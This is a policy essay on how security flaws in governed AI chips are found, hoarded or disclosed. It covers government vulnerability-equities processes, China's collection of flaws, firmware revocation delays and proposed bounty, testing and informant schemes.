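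Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that held for the new submissions in 2023, the board withheld at most three of them. At that rate, it would have taken the board more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released. That is possible, but the board may instead have withheld more in the past than the 90% figure suggests. The page doesn't give the number withheld or the number exempted, and it doesn't separate hardware from software.

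Very little of the process is law. Congress requires the annual reports, but a president can change the rest after notifying the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zero Day that the Trump administration could easily reverse the presumption in favor of disclosure, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them.

AI may have the opposite effect by making secrets shorter-lived. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that monthly public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Much of that growth could come from newly written software or from products that nobody used to examine, so it doesn't measure how often flaws are rediscovered. But if the rediscovery rate *q* for chip firmware also doubled, from 0.145 to 0.29,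 the example owner's secret would fall in value from $144 million to about $110 million, and a state's secrets would expire sooner. An outsider would then have a one-in-four chance of finding a secret flaw between one annual review and the next, which makes annual reviews look slow. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires changes to how the United States keeps them for offensive use.

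The government has meanwhile begun collecting flaws found by others. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) calls a new model for cyber defence. Companies may submit flaws that AI has found. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes them to makers through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University.

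Gold Eagle handles software, and its priorities would not suit governed chips. Jay Gazlay of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in October that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he advised concentrating on systems exposed to the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to have used. A physical attack on an AI chip that nobody has yet used would rank near the bottom on both criteria.

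Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the director of the NSA among the clearinghouse's members. There is no public evidence that the NSA uses the reports for its own operations, but a foreign company might hesitate to report a flaw to a body that includes the head of an agency known to exploit such flaws.

### The British process

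In Britain, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ runs the process, and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has the most influence. The agencies made the process public in *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* (2018), acknowledging that they don't disclose every flaw they find. A panel of technical experts considers a flaw first, and a board with members from other departments may then consider it. Tech Monitor describes a third body, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, that checks whether the process is working and advises on the hardest cases. The chief executive has the final say. SecurityWeek pointed out that this puts a defensive agency in charge, but one that is still part of GCHQ.

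GCHQ's criteria cover whether anyone can fix or limit the flaw, how much the intelligence agencies need it, and how much harm it could do if someone else found it. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review each decision within 12 months. GCHQ's published policy excludes flaws in products that the maker no longer supports, because nobody would issue a fix. A flaw in a chip's permanent code would also go unfixed, even while the chip is still on sale, because the maker can't repair it. A verifier that knew about the flaw could stop trusting the chip, but the policy doesn't account for that benefit.

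Britain has more outside scrutiny than the United States. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent overseer of the intelligence agencies, has been legally required to oversee the equities process since December 8, 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. The commissioner's staff sat in on a board meeting in 2019, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* confirms that the starting position is always to disclose. That year they found GCHQ's individual decisions careful, but questioned how far it was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret. The commissioner complained about getting no extra money for this work in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

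The British process has produced at least one important disclosure. Lawfare discussed a major flaw that the NCSC reported to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2019. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the CSE, uses a similar framework to weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the risk to systems Canadians rely on.

### Secrets that nobody else can use

Agencies often justify keeping a flaw secret by arguing that no rival could exploit it. Americans call this NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005, gave the example of a weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. If only the NSA has the computers, the agency loses a source of intelligence by telling the maker, and nobody is safer.

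Others can exploit a flaw that a state keeps secret even if they never rediscover it. The NSA kept a Windows flaw for more than five years and built an attack called EternalBlue on it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the attack and published it in April 2017. The following month, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March, but many users had not installed it.

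For governed chips, NOBUS reasoning is weaker still. A physical attack might require a first-class laboratory and the destruction of a hundred chips. Criminals and most companies could not manage that, but a rival state whose firms own hundreds of thousands of chips could. It may even have more chips to practise on than the agency that found the flaw. An agency that assumes difficult attacks are safe to keep secret would therefore underestimate the risk that a hostile state will discover them.

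States differ in what they gain from a flaw.

| The state's position | If it keeps the flaw | If it reports the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Its companies own governed chips, and it doesn't rely on their attestation | They can evade the limits | They may lose that ability |
| It relies on attestation and doesn't spy through the chips | It gains almost nothing, and rivals may already be cheating | The maker may repair the chips, or the verifier can stop trusting them |
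| It relies on attestation and can spy through the flaw | It gains intelligence, but rivals may be cheating | It loses the intelligence and may restore the checks |
| It has signed an AI treaty and owns governed chips itself | It can cheat, and so can any other party that finds the flaw | It gives up cheating and makes it harder for others |

China is closest to the first position under American export rules, and the United States is in the third. The choice in the third position depends on four quantities, and a state does better to report the flaw if

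pfD > G

where *p* is the chance that a rival has the flaw or will find it, *D* is the damage the rival could then do, *f* is the share of that damage that reporting would prevent, and *G* is the intelligence the state would give up. Suppose the intelligence is worth $50 million and a rival could do $500 million of damage. If reporting would prevent 40% of it, the state should report whenever it thinks the chance of a rival having the flaw is above 25%. If reporting would prevent only 10%, even certainty that the rival had the flaw would leave the state no better off for reporting it. States that rely on governed chips are therefore more likely to disclose flaws if they can do something useful with the knowledge, such as refusing attestation from the affected chips.

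A flaw's intelligence value also depends on whether exploiting it requires physical access. An agency that wants to see what a foreign laboratory is training would prize a flaw it could exploit over a network. A physical flaw is usually much less useful, unless the agency can intercept the chips before they are delivered, as the NSA did with Cisco routers, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. An American agency should therefore be fairly willing to report physical flaws in governed chips, which are the flaws that owners are most likely to hoard.

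A state can sometimes protect itself without disclosing anything. In 2017 Positive Technologies described an undocumented setting that switched off most of the security engine in Intel processors. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for customers in an American government security programme. A government with similar protection against a flaw in AI chips would have less need to get the flaw fixed for everyone else.

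Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic about intelligence agencies in Part III of the three-part study *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They expect agencies to look for attempts to get around governed chips and report them to an international body, much as agencies do with nuclear weapons technology. That seems plausible for violations, but an agency can report that a data centre is cheating without explaining the flaw behind it, and may prefer to keep the flaw for itself.

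### How flaws reach the Chinese state

China collects flaws on a larger scale. It requires makers to report them to the industry ministry within two days, and also gathers them from companies, universities and hacking contests. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry shares reports with the national computer emergency response centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Two other partners, the security company Topsec and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, have past links to military hacking.

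The MSS also runs its own vulnerability database. Cary and Del Rosso identified 151 companies that supplied it in 2023. From the programme's membership requirements, they calculated that these companies must employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These are quotas, so the real numbers could be higher, or lower if the MSS doesn't enforce them.

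States can also obtain flaws through hacking contests. Chinese teams used to win large prizes at Pwn2Own, but in 2018 the government stopped them from competing abroad and Chinese companies started the Tianfu Cup. Its first top prize, $200,000, went to an attack on the iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws two months later. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese hackers had used the attack in the meantime to spy on Uyghurs, and that American officials had traced it to the contest. This is some of the best evidence that a flaw shown in public went to the state before the manufacturer could fix it, although the account of how the state got it relies on unnamed sources.

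Later evidence fits the same pattern. Files leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a contractor that hacked for Chinese agencies, include chats in which employees discuss getting Tianfu Cup flaws through the police. According to DeSombre Bernsen's 2025 study for the Atlantic Council, Chinese agencies buy from many such contractors in a decentralised market, while the United States relies on a few large, trusted ones. In July 2025 Chinese groups began attacking Microsoft's SharePoint software the day before Microsoft released its fixes. Microsoft investigated whether a security firm that receives its early warnings had leaked the details. In August it stopped sending sample attack code to firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government.

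Much of this evidence shows that intelligence services receive flaws, but not whether they use them. A service that receives a flaw may already know about it, and one that exploits a flaw may have found it independently. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that a rise in Chinese attacks using unpublished flaws probably reflected the first year of the reporting rules, but better detection could explain part of it. The statistical evidence is more direct. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found that the MSS database was unusually slow to publish some flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The database's operators then changed the original publication dates of at least 267 entries, which made the delays harder to see.

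None of the public cases involves a flaw in the root of trust of an AI chip. The system could still matter a great deal for governed chips, because a ministry can pass one company's discovery to all the others. Washington recently approved roughly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies. If the state shared a fleet-wide flaw with the owners of that many governed chips, the flaw would be worth about $15.5 billion at the earlier figure of $17,200 a chip. More people would then know about the flaw, but even at a *q* of 0.50 the total would be about $7.1 billion. Smaller owners would benefit most, since they could never have paid for the search.

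A company ordered to share a flaw it found might lose some of its advantage over competitors. That risk would give it a reason to hide the flaw from its own government, but not a reason to tell the American maker.

### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain what the regulator called backdoor risks in the H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. Two weeks earlier, NVIDIA had said that the US government would let it resume sales of the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked NVIDIA for supporting documents but published no technical evidence.

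NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. David Reber, its chief security officer, followed with the essay against kill switches, in which he compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

The accusation is consistent with the idea that owners hoard flaws. The regulator was complaining about a feature that an outsider could use against Chinese owners, who have reason to object to it. It did not mention any flaw that would help an owner escape American restrictions. The regulator may also have had commercial motives, since the government wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in the following weeks.

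If the regulator had evidence, NVIDIA could not have used the public statement to fix anything. If it had none, NVIDIA still could not easily prove that its chips were clean, because outsiders can't inspect the full design. Aarne and Petrie expect such suspicion to grow if governed chips become part of an international agreement. They note that people have long suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards, and think a hidden weakness could be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences.

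They suggest, among other things, an open design that rival states write together, justifying each choice to one another. If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. A hidden weakness in one processor would not be enough to control the chip. They suggest this might raise the mechanism's cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. But an owner state trying to cheat already knows its own bloc's processor in detail, so it would mainly need a flaw in the other one. Both blocs would also have to trust whatever compares the processors' outputs and the enclosure around it.

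### Public money that brings flaws to light

Governments also fund researchers who publish their findings. The 2010 American charter exempts flaws found in open, unclassified research with federal funding, including work at national laboratories and universities, so those researchers can report what they find without waiting for the board. The academics who helped discover Spectre had funding from the European Research Council, the US National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CISPA, a German research centre funded mainly by the federal government, helped discover CacheWarp, a 2023 flaw in AMD's confidential computing. The attacker in CacheWarp is whoever operates the server, which is the position a chip owner is in. AMD issued a fix for one generation of its processors.

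In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. Like a governed chip, it contained a mechanism that its owner might want to defeat. The NSA gave prototype devices to outside researchers, and in 1994 one of them, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while denying the government access. Blaze published the finding, and the scheme collapsed within a few years. The government learned about a flaw that favoured owners because it had given the hardware to someone who wasn't trying to evade government access.

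DARPA tried something similar on a larger scale in 2020. It had paid several teams to design processors that would block whole classes of software attack, and from July to October it ran a bounty called FETT (Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering) to test them. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the designs and found ten valid flaws, seven critical and three high-severity. That is about 1,300 hours per flaw, or $130,000 of work at $100 an hour, which is more than Intel's top bounty.

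For FETT, DARPA put the designs on reprogrammable hardware in Amazon's cloud, where researchers could attack them remotely, so it did not have to hand out any chips. A government could test a governed chip's firmware and logic the same way before any chips were manufactured, and researchers would not need to buy a $30,000 processor. However, nobody in FETT could attempt a physical attack. Most of the critical flaws came from interactions between hardware, firmware and the operating system, so testing a root of trust on its own might also miss some problems that appear in a finished server.

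Current programmes do more to prepare for this kind of testing than to fund it. NIST's *Hardware Security*, last updated in September 2025, proposes work on testing finished chips, a public collection of faulty designs for trying out security tools, and better records of hardware flaws. Better records would help a verifier, because the public catalogues were built around software and often contain little information about which chips a flaw affects. None of the proposals is specifically about AI chips.

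At a NIST workshop in January 2026, people from industry, universities and government called for evidence-based ways to judge whether hardware is trustworthy. The workshop summary, *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026), lists AI hardware security among its subjects and recommends procurement requirements as an incentive for makers. A large government order could influence a chip maker more than any bounty if the contract required results on physical attacks.

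Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has gone further on governed chips, commissioning a study by Aarne and Petrie. Aarne and Petrie favour starting from open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose limited resources governments could easily increase. They expect firmware and chip logic to be fairly easy to check after the fact, but think the physical defences may need a new design because the science is less mature. Public money would probably do the most good on physical defences, which few outsiders can afford to test.

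## What does a report achieve when the owner controls the update?

When someone reports a flaw in a governed chip's firmware, the maker can write a fix, but a hostile owner doesn't have to install it. For this reason, Rohlf expected patching to be harder than it is for ordinary software. The verifier's main power is revocation, which means refusing to accept statements from chips or firmware versions known to be flawed. Revocation hurts an owner only to the extent that the owner needs the verifier's approval.

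### Refusing old firmware

NVIDIA's attestation service already has the parts needed for revocation. Before the service trusts its reference values for genuine firmware, it checks with a separate service that the certificate behind them is still valid, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate for an old firmware version, chips running that version should fail the check. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a milder status, "hold", for which the service issues a warning, and the verifier would then have to decide whether to accept the chip.

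Revocation works only if the owner can't pass off a flawed chip as a repaired one. *SoK*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel's older attestation system let a processor derive signing keys only for its current security version and earlier ones, so keys stolen from a flawed version should not work for the repaired one. This doesn't help if the flaw is in code that can't be changed and runs before the chip derives its keys. The 2026 Caliptra flaw was in unchangeable boot code, so a verifier would have to refuse every chip built with the flawed version.

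An owner might also install an update to pass a check and then return to the old version. Intel's processors guard against this by refusing to load microcode (the lowest-level code that controls the processor) with a lower version number than the one they are running (Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice on Intel's support forum). NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out returning to version 1.7.1 or earlier once a Hopper server has firmware 1.8.0. These rules apply only to chips that have installed the newer version. An owner could keep some chips that it never updates, so the verifier also needs to know how many chips the owner has.

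Attestations also go out of date. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found that customers get no notice when a cloud company changes the firmware beneath their software, so they don't know when to ask for a new attestation. They have to trust the company to update in time. A verifier that can't trust the owner would need to demand fresh attestations on its own schedule.

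### Intel's twelve months

Intel has a well-documented procedure for this, called trusted computing base recovery. It covers two features that protect data from whoever operates the server: SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. When Intel discloses a flaw that affects them, it publishes new reference data for verifiers. A verifier that requests the "early" data can immediately tell which machines lack the fix. Intel updates the default data, called "standard", 12 months later.

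According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel disclosed a group of TDX flaws on February 10, 2026, but its default verification data won't require the fixes until February 10, 2027. Until then, a verifier that keeps the default setting will treat machines without those fixes as up to date. A regulator can be stricter, because Intel lets any party do the checking and choose its own standards.

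Intel has explained that if unpatched machines failed immediately, a service could turn away a large share of its users. Even willing owners can be slow to update, partly because some fixes require new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer. Van Schaik and colleagues examined six manufacturers' updates for six SGX flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2020. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to offer a fix for half its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These are the times until fixes became available, and many owners probably installed them later or not at all.

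Updating has become easier since then. The February 2026 fixes need only a new software module, which a suitably equipped server can load without restarting. But several of the fixes from August 2025 still required new start-up firmware.

The delay is valuable to a hostile owner. In the earlier example, a secret was worth $79 million to an owner of 10,000 chips when *q*, the rate at which the secret gets out, was 0.50. That assumed the owner's gains stopped as soon as the maker learned of the flaw. If the gains continued for another 52 days, the secret would be worth about $85 million. If they continued for 12 months, it would be worth about $116 million, almost as much as it would be worth if outsiders found flaws half as often and the verifier acted at once.

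### A flaw that kept passing the check

Such a delay put a blockchain called Secret Network at risk in 2022. It used SGX to keep its users' transactions private, and every participating machine held a copy of the same master key. Researchers had privately told Intel on December 5, 2021 about a flaw that could expose secrets protected by SGX, and the flaw became public on August 9, 2022. Affected machines could still pass attestation and join the network. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, Intel originally planned to start rejecting them on March 7, 2023, 15 months after the private report. It moved the date up to November 29, 2022 for some machines, but only to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

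Another group of researchers warned Secret Network's developers at the start of October, and within days the developers had blocked all new machines without waiting for Intel. A month later they began admitting processor types that did not have the flaw. A verifier could do the same with governed chips, refusing every chip of a given model until it knew which were safe. But before the freeze, someone with a vulnerable machine could already have joined and kept a copy of the master key to decrypt later. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered by then were potentially vulnerable. Revoking a governed chip's firmware would likewise not undo training that the owner had already finished.

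PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray films, made the opposite choice and kept accepting out-of-date machines, because few customers would install new start-up firmware to watch a film. A regulator would find it easier to get updates installed, since data centres employ people to do this. But cutting off a large, honest cloud company that had fallen behind on updates would be expensive, so the regulator might make a similar concession.

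Verifiers also have to allow for mistakes. Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that in May 2025 Intel's service required a start-up firmware update from some machines when a simpler update should have been enough. NVIDIA has warned that a Hopper GPU with an older driver may fail attestation because of a legitimate memory repair. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate an owner, but not proof that the owner cheated.

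### Tying the licence to the update

A chip that only reports its location will keep computing after it fails attestation. Its owner may lose access to future chips but can still use the ones it has. A renewable licence gives the verifier more power, because the issuer can refuse to renew it until the owner installs the update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes licences that last for days, long enough to restore a broken connection. An owner who refused an update could then lose the use of its chips within about a week.

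A compulsory update works against an owner who is faking a chip's location but still needs a licence to run it. An owner who has already bypassed the licence check can ignore the update, because those chips can run without renewal. The issuer would see only that licence requests for them had stopped. If requests for 10,000 chips stopped soon after an update became compulsory, that would be suspicious, but the owner could say it had retired the chips, and inspectors would have to check in person.

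Owners can also reasonably object to compulsory updates. The Chinese regulator that alleged backdoors in NVIDIA's H20 chip would be unlikely to welcome an order to install new American firmware within days. Even an honest owner might want time to examine the update, but each extra day also helps owners who are exploiting the flaw.

If an owner has extracted a chip's private key, updating the firmware may not help, and the verifier has to refuse that key. TEE.fail exposed attestation keys through a physical attack and used a genuine Intel key in an automated service that produced false attestations. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that those attestations would fail. It also told verifiers to refresh their copies of the lists, because the false attestations would still pass against an old copy. Intel could respond because the research was public. An owner who used a stolen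 key only on its own machines would give Intel no warning.

### Flaws that no update can fix

When a flaw is in the circuitry or in fixed code, firmware that loads later can sometimes block the attack. Otherwise, a full repair means replacing the chip. For example, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That number of chips is realistic, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives estimates of 2.5 million to 4.5 million H100s for 2023 and 2024. Replacing those at the same price would cost $75 billion to $135 billion.

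A verifier might need to replace only the chips whose owners it distrusts. Replacing the roughly 900,000 chips that the US government recently approved for Chinese companies would cost about $27 billion at $30,000 each, and the owners would have to hand over the old ones. A maker that might have to pay even part of that cost has a strong reason to keep quiet about an unfixable flaw, so a finder who reports only to the maker may achieve nothing for the verifier.

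If nobody replaces the chips or finds another way to stop the cheating, the owner gains as much from a flaw that outsiders discover early as from one that stays secret. In the example, that gain is about $197 million over the chips' five-year life.

The verifier has cheaper options. It can stop relying on attestation from that chip model and send inspectors, or it can add monitoring devices outside the chip. Baker and colleagues think some of these devices could be fitted to insecure chips already in use. To guard against physical attacks, Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to consider how well the machine is physically protected, and notes that a cloud company can prove which machines it controls. Such proof may reassure the company's customers, but for a governed chip it would only confirm that the possible attacker controls the chip.

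Another approach is to design the chip so that a single flaw doesn't defeat it. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each able to block part of the chip's work without a valid licence. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100-sized chip. If the circuits used several different designs, a flaw in one design would leave the others working. But the keys for checking licences would be built into the circuitry, so a thief who stole the matching signing key could issue licences that the chips would permanently accept. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage. This is still a proposal, and it would not help with chips already sold.

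### Whether to publish

The decision to publish depends partly on whether a fix exists and whether hostile owners already know about the flaw. The table lists a sensible response in each case and what a bounty would achieve.

| | Hostile owners don't know | Hostile owners already know |
|---|---|---|
| **An update can fix it** | Require the update quickly, then publish. The bounty prevents cheating. | Require the update at once, then publish. The bounty cuts the cheating short. |
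| **No update can fix it** | Warn verifiers and hold back the details. The bounty buys time and a better next chip. | Warn verifiers and say publicly that the attestation is unreliable. The bounty stops verifiers trusting false statements. |

When an update can fix the flaw, the main question is when to publish the details. Owners can compare the old and new firmware to find out what changed, so withholding the details protects the verifier only briefly. If no hostile owner has used the flaw and the verifier enforces the update quickly, the bounty could prevent the whole $172 million gain in the example where *q* is 0.06. If an owner is already using the flaw and the chips have three years left, stopping the cheating at once would cost the owner about $130 million. A 12-month grace period would reduce that loss to $82 million, making the report worth much less to the verifier.

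Deciding whether to publish a flaw is harder when it can't be fixed. Publishing it may help owners who would never have found it, while keeping it secret leaves verifiers trusting false statements. Suppose publication would cause $100 million of damage by letting more owners cheat, and a verifier who knew about the flaw could prevent $300 million of damage if someone were already exploiting it. Publishing is then better than telling nobody if the chance that someone is already exploiting it is more than one in three.

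Telling only the verifiers could prevent the same $300 million in damage without teaching other owners the attack, unless the secret leaked. If each person who knew the secret had an independent 2% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak would be 18% with ten people and 64% with 50. Even at 64%, the expected damage would be $64 million, less than the $100 million from publication. Such an arrangement can work, since competing bank-card laboratories already share confidential attack methods.

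The calculation leaves out some benefits of publication. Publication warns customers and verifiers who weren't on the list, lets other researchers look for related flaws, and makes it harder for a maker to keep selling the chip unchanged. A leak might reach hostile owners without giving anyone else these benefits. Under an AI treaty, the list of verifiers might even include a state whose own companies want to cheat, so telling every verifier would mean telling an owner.

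If a regulator suddenly stops accepting attestation from one chip model, owners of that model will suspect a flaw and may start looking for it. Baker and colleagues suggest making some details of a verification system public and keeping others secret, so that owners can't be sure what checks they face. A regulator could apply this by announcing extra inspections for several models at once, without saying which one had the flaw.

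If hostile owners don't yet know about an unfixable flaw, a bounty gives the verifier time to prepare those inspections and the maker a chance to remove the flaw from its next model. But the verifier will rarely be certain that the owners don't know. A well-funded owner could presumably have found the physical attacks before academics published them in 2025.

Publishing a vulnerability does less harm if hostile owners already know about it, especially when the attack needs a laboratory that smaller owners don't have. The verifier can use the report to decide which data centres to inspect and whether to approve further exports to the owner. If it can neither inspect nor block exports, it will learn through the bounty that the attestations are worthless, but the owner will go on using the chips as before.

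## Which arrangements could bring owner-held flaws to light?

Chip makers' bounties mostly miss the flaws that owners hide, and no law now in force clearly requires an owner to report one. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several other arrangements, which the table below compares. The costs are rough estimates, explained later. The last row differs from the rest because its inspectors look for cheating and don't need to know which flaw made it possible.

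| Arrangement | Whom it pays | Which finder it reaches | Rough cost | How a hostile owner would respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | Laboratories | Hired specialists | $10 million per chip model | Search again later with better tools |
| Bounty with free chips | Outsiders who succeed | Academics, freelancers, very small owners | $7.6 million a year | Enter its own people and hold back their best flaws |
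| Share of fines | Informants | The owner's staff and suppliers | Mostly paid by violators | Keep the work in a small team abroad |
| Anonymous prize | Anyone who can prove a break | The owner's engineers and contractors | $10 million, if anyone wins | Pay its staff to stay quiet |
| Joint testing by rival states | State laboratories | Government researchers | Years of negotiation | Keep what only it has found |
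| Inspection and monitoring | Inspectors and device makers | Nobody | $40 per chip a year, plus monitoring devices | Refuse entry or attack the monitors |

### Testing before the chip goes on sale

CNAS (2024) recommended that the US Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security set up a red-teaming programme for AI chips, in which the government would in effect pay people to act like hostile owners. It also recommended flexible export licensing so that on-chip enforcement could be introduced in stages.

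Almost three years later, neither department seems to have created such a programme. Huizenga's June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act doesn't create one either. It does require officials to estimate the cost of tampering, which they could hardly do without paying someone to attempt it. But the first estimate would be due two years after the law passes, so probably not before the end of 2028.

A programme with the same budget as the owner's laboratory in the earlier example would cost $10 million over two years, or about $11 a chip if the maker then sold 900,000 chips. The programme looks cheap next to the $172 million that one owner of 10,000 chips could gain from a flaw the testers missed.

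However, the testers have to find every serious flaw, while the owner needs only one. If a design has three such flaws and the testers have a 70% chance of finding each, they have only a 34% chance of finding all three. The owner can also keep looking after the chip goes on sale, so testing would need to continue for as long as the chips were in use.

Introducing the mechanism in stages limits the damage from flaws the testers miss. The first governed chips could go to owners with little reason to cheat, while the design is still easy to change. But a patient owner who found a flaw at that stage would gain by saying nothing until more of its chips used the mechanism.

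Chipmakers might pay for the testing if it let them sell more chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga, proposes a higher export limit as the incentive. Companies in certain countries could buy up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence if the chips had certified security features, but only 200 otherwise. At the $25,000 a chip that Burga's figures imply, certification would be worth up to $37.5 million a year in extra sales to each customer. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would scrap the rules Burga wanted to amend, but the idea would work with any export limit.

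Under this plan, the maker would have to prove that its chips resist tampering, and that defeating the protections on more chips takes proportionally more time or money. It would also have to report successful tampering immediately, and the department could then withdraw the certificate. This gives the maker a strong reason to test its chips before certification, but also a reason to search less thoroughly for flaws afterwards. The laboratories should therefore report to the verifier as well as to the maker, and certifiers should check the laboratories' work, as they do for bank cards. Burga would not use certification to justify exports to China or Russia, because a determined state might still get around the protections.

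### Free chips and rewards for physical attacks

A bounty can reach people who don't work for a laboratory. For physical attacks on AI chips, the programme would also have to supply the hardware. In the earlier example, a researcher given three chips needed a $400,000 reward to justify half a year's work with a one-in-four chance of success. A programme that supported 40 such attempts a year would spend $3.6 million on 120 chips and $4 million on ten rewards.

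It could instead pay each group $100,000 for trying, which would also cost $4 million a year. University groups would probably prefer this, since most can't afford to work for half a year and earn nothing three times out of four. But a group that is paid whether or not it succeeds has less reason to persist, so a mixture of grants and rewards might work best.

Nobody seems to run a programme like this for AI chips. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for work on governed chips, including red-teaming, but the money also had to cover designs, prototypes and enclosures. In July 2026 Texas A&M SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* invited teams to attack chip designs with AI agents. Such a contest costs far less because nobody has to ruin a finished chip, but that also means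 it can't test how well a finished chip withstands laboratory attacks.

If makers won't pay for reports of physical attacks, a government could, and it could then set the terms, most importantly that each report goes to the verifier and the maker at the same time. Export law would complicate such a programme. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export and need a licence. An American programme might therefore have to turn away some foreign students, or keep the maker's design documents from them.

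A $400,000 reward would persuade even some owners to report a flaw. At the earlier figure of $17,200 per freed chip, an owner with 23 chips or fewer would make more by reporting the flaw than by using it. A large owner would be more likely to enter its own engineers under other names. They could study the design documents, report a few minor flaws to keep their places, and save the most useful ones for their employer. The free chips would matter little to an owner who already has thousands, so the organisers should worry mainly about the documents.

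### A share of the fine

An outside researcher can't report what only the owner's engineers know. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay those engineers out of their employer's fines. The Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. A House committee had sent its own version to the full House in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but there is no sign that the full House has voted on it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, leaders have agreed to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, but this bill isn't one of them. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

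Reporting a flaw that the owner has found but not used would almost certainly earn nothing. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would pay informants only when their information leads to a fine of more than $1 million for breaking export law, and finding a flaw in one's own chip doesn't break export law.

A flaw that an owner is exploiting is more promising. If an owner makes smuggled chips appear to be in Malaysia, the smuggling is a violation, and an engineer who explains the false location reports helps prove it. Bypassing a limit on computation would be a violation only if a regulation or an export licence imposed the limit. The chip-security rules in Huizenga's draft could impose one, but the Commerce Department hasn't written them yet.

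Even a successful case might not reveal the flaw. The bill rewards information about the violation, so an engineer could hand over shipping records without explaining how the owner fooled the location check. The award must be between 10 and 30% of the fine collected and depends partly on how useful the information was, so the department could encourage fuller reports by paying more for them. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a statement from the sponsor's office that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have made deals worth more than $100 million each. If the fine were twice the value of a $100 million deal, the award could range from $20 million to $60 million.

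Many of the people who know about owner-held flaws could claim an award. Informants don't have to be American, and they can report anonymously through a lawyer, although the department may require a name before it pays. The bill excludes individuals on sanctions or export blacklists, but an engineer at a blacklisted company could still qualify. Someone who obtained the information through a crime could lose the award, so an engineer who copied the employer's attack code would be taking a risk. The bill also entitles informants who lose their jobs to reinstatement and double back pay, but they would have to sue in an American court, so this protection would do little for an engineer in Shenzhen.

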